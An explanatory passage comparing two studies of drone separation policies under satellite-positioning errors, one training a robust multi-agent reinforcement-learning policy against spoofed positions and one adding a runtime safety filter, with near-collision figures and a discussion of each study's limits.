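Satellite positioning is a good test case because both attackers and tall buildings can cause errors in it. In the simulation used by *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, delivery drones on fixed routes adjust their speed to stay at least 100 metres apart. At each step, an attacker has a set probability of shifting the reported positions by up to 60 metres in each direction, an error size based on measurements in cities. An ordinary policy avoided almost all near-collisions until this probability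 exceeded about 25%, and the robust policy did so until about 35%. At 95%, the ordinary policy had roughly 18 near-collisions per episode and the robust policy had roughly 5.

These errors are realistic in size but not in pattern. Each false reading is independent of the last, whereas an error caused by reflections from a building can persist while the drone flies past it, and a careful attacker gradually moves the reported position away from the true one. According to the paper, the policy's advantage would probably shrink if errors persisted. The paper also compares the policy only with an undefended one, so the results cannot show whether training with simple random noise would have worked as well.

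Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, model a steady error instead. They leave the ordinary policy unchanged but give it a more dangerous version of the traffic, in which each pair of drones is closer together and approaching faster than reported. Their filter assumes position errors of up to 42 metres in each direction. The table gives near-collisions per episode.

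| Largest position error in each direction | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The filter works very well against errors chosen to hide danger. When positions are accurate, it appears to cause near-collisions: there were eight in 100 episodes, compared with two without it. But chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine. An ordinary fault is as likely to make two drones seem too close as too far apart. When they already seem too close, the filter makes them seem closer still, so natural errors may cause more false alarms than these tests suggest. Zongo and Wei also tried overriding the policy's actions whenever a safety formula classed them as dangerous, but this made almost no difference.

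The two drone studies use similar airspace and the same maximum position error, but an undefended policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode under frequent independent errors and 0.67 under the largest steady ones. The pattern of the errors can evidently matter as much as their size. Neither study replayed positioning errors recorded on city flights, including slow drifts and lost signals, in its simulator. Doing so would directly test the defences against ordinary faults.
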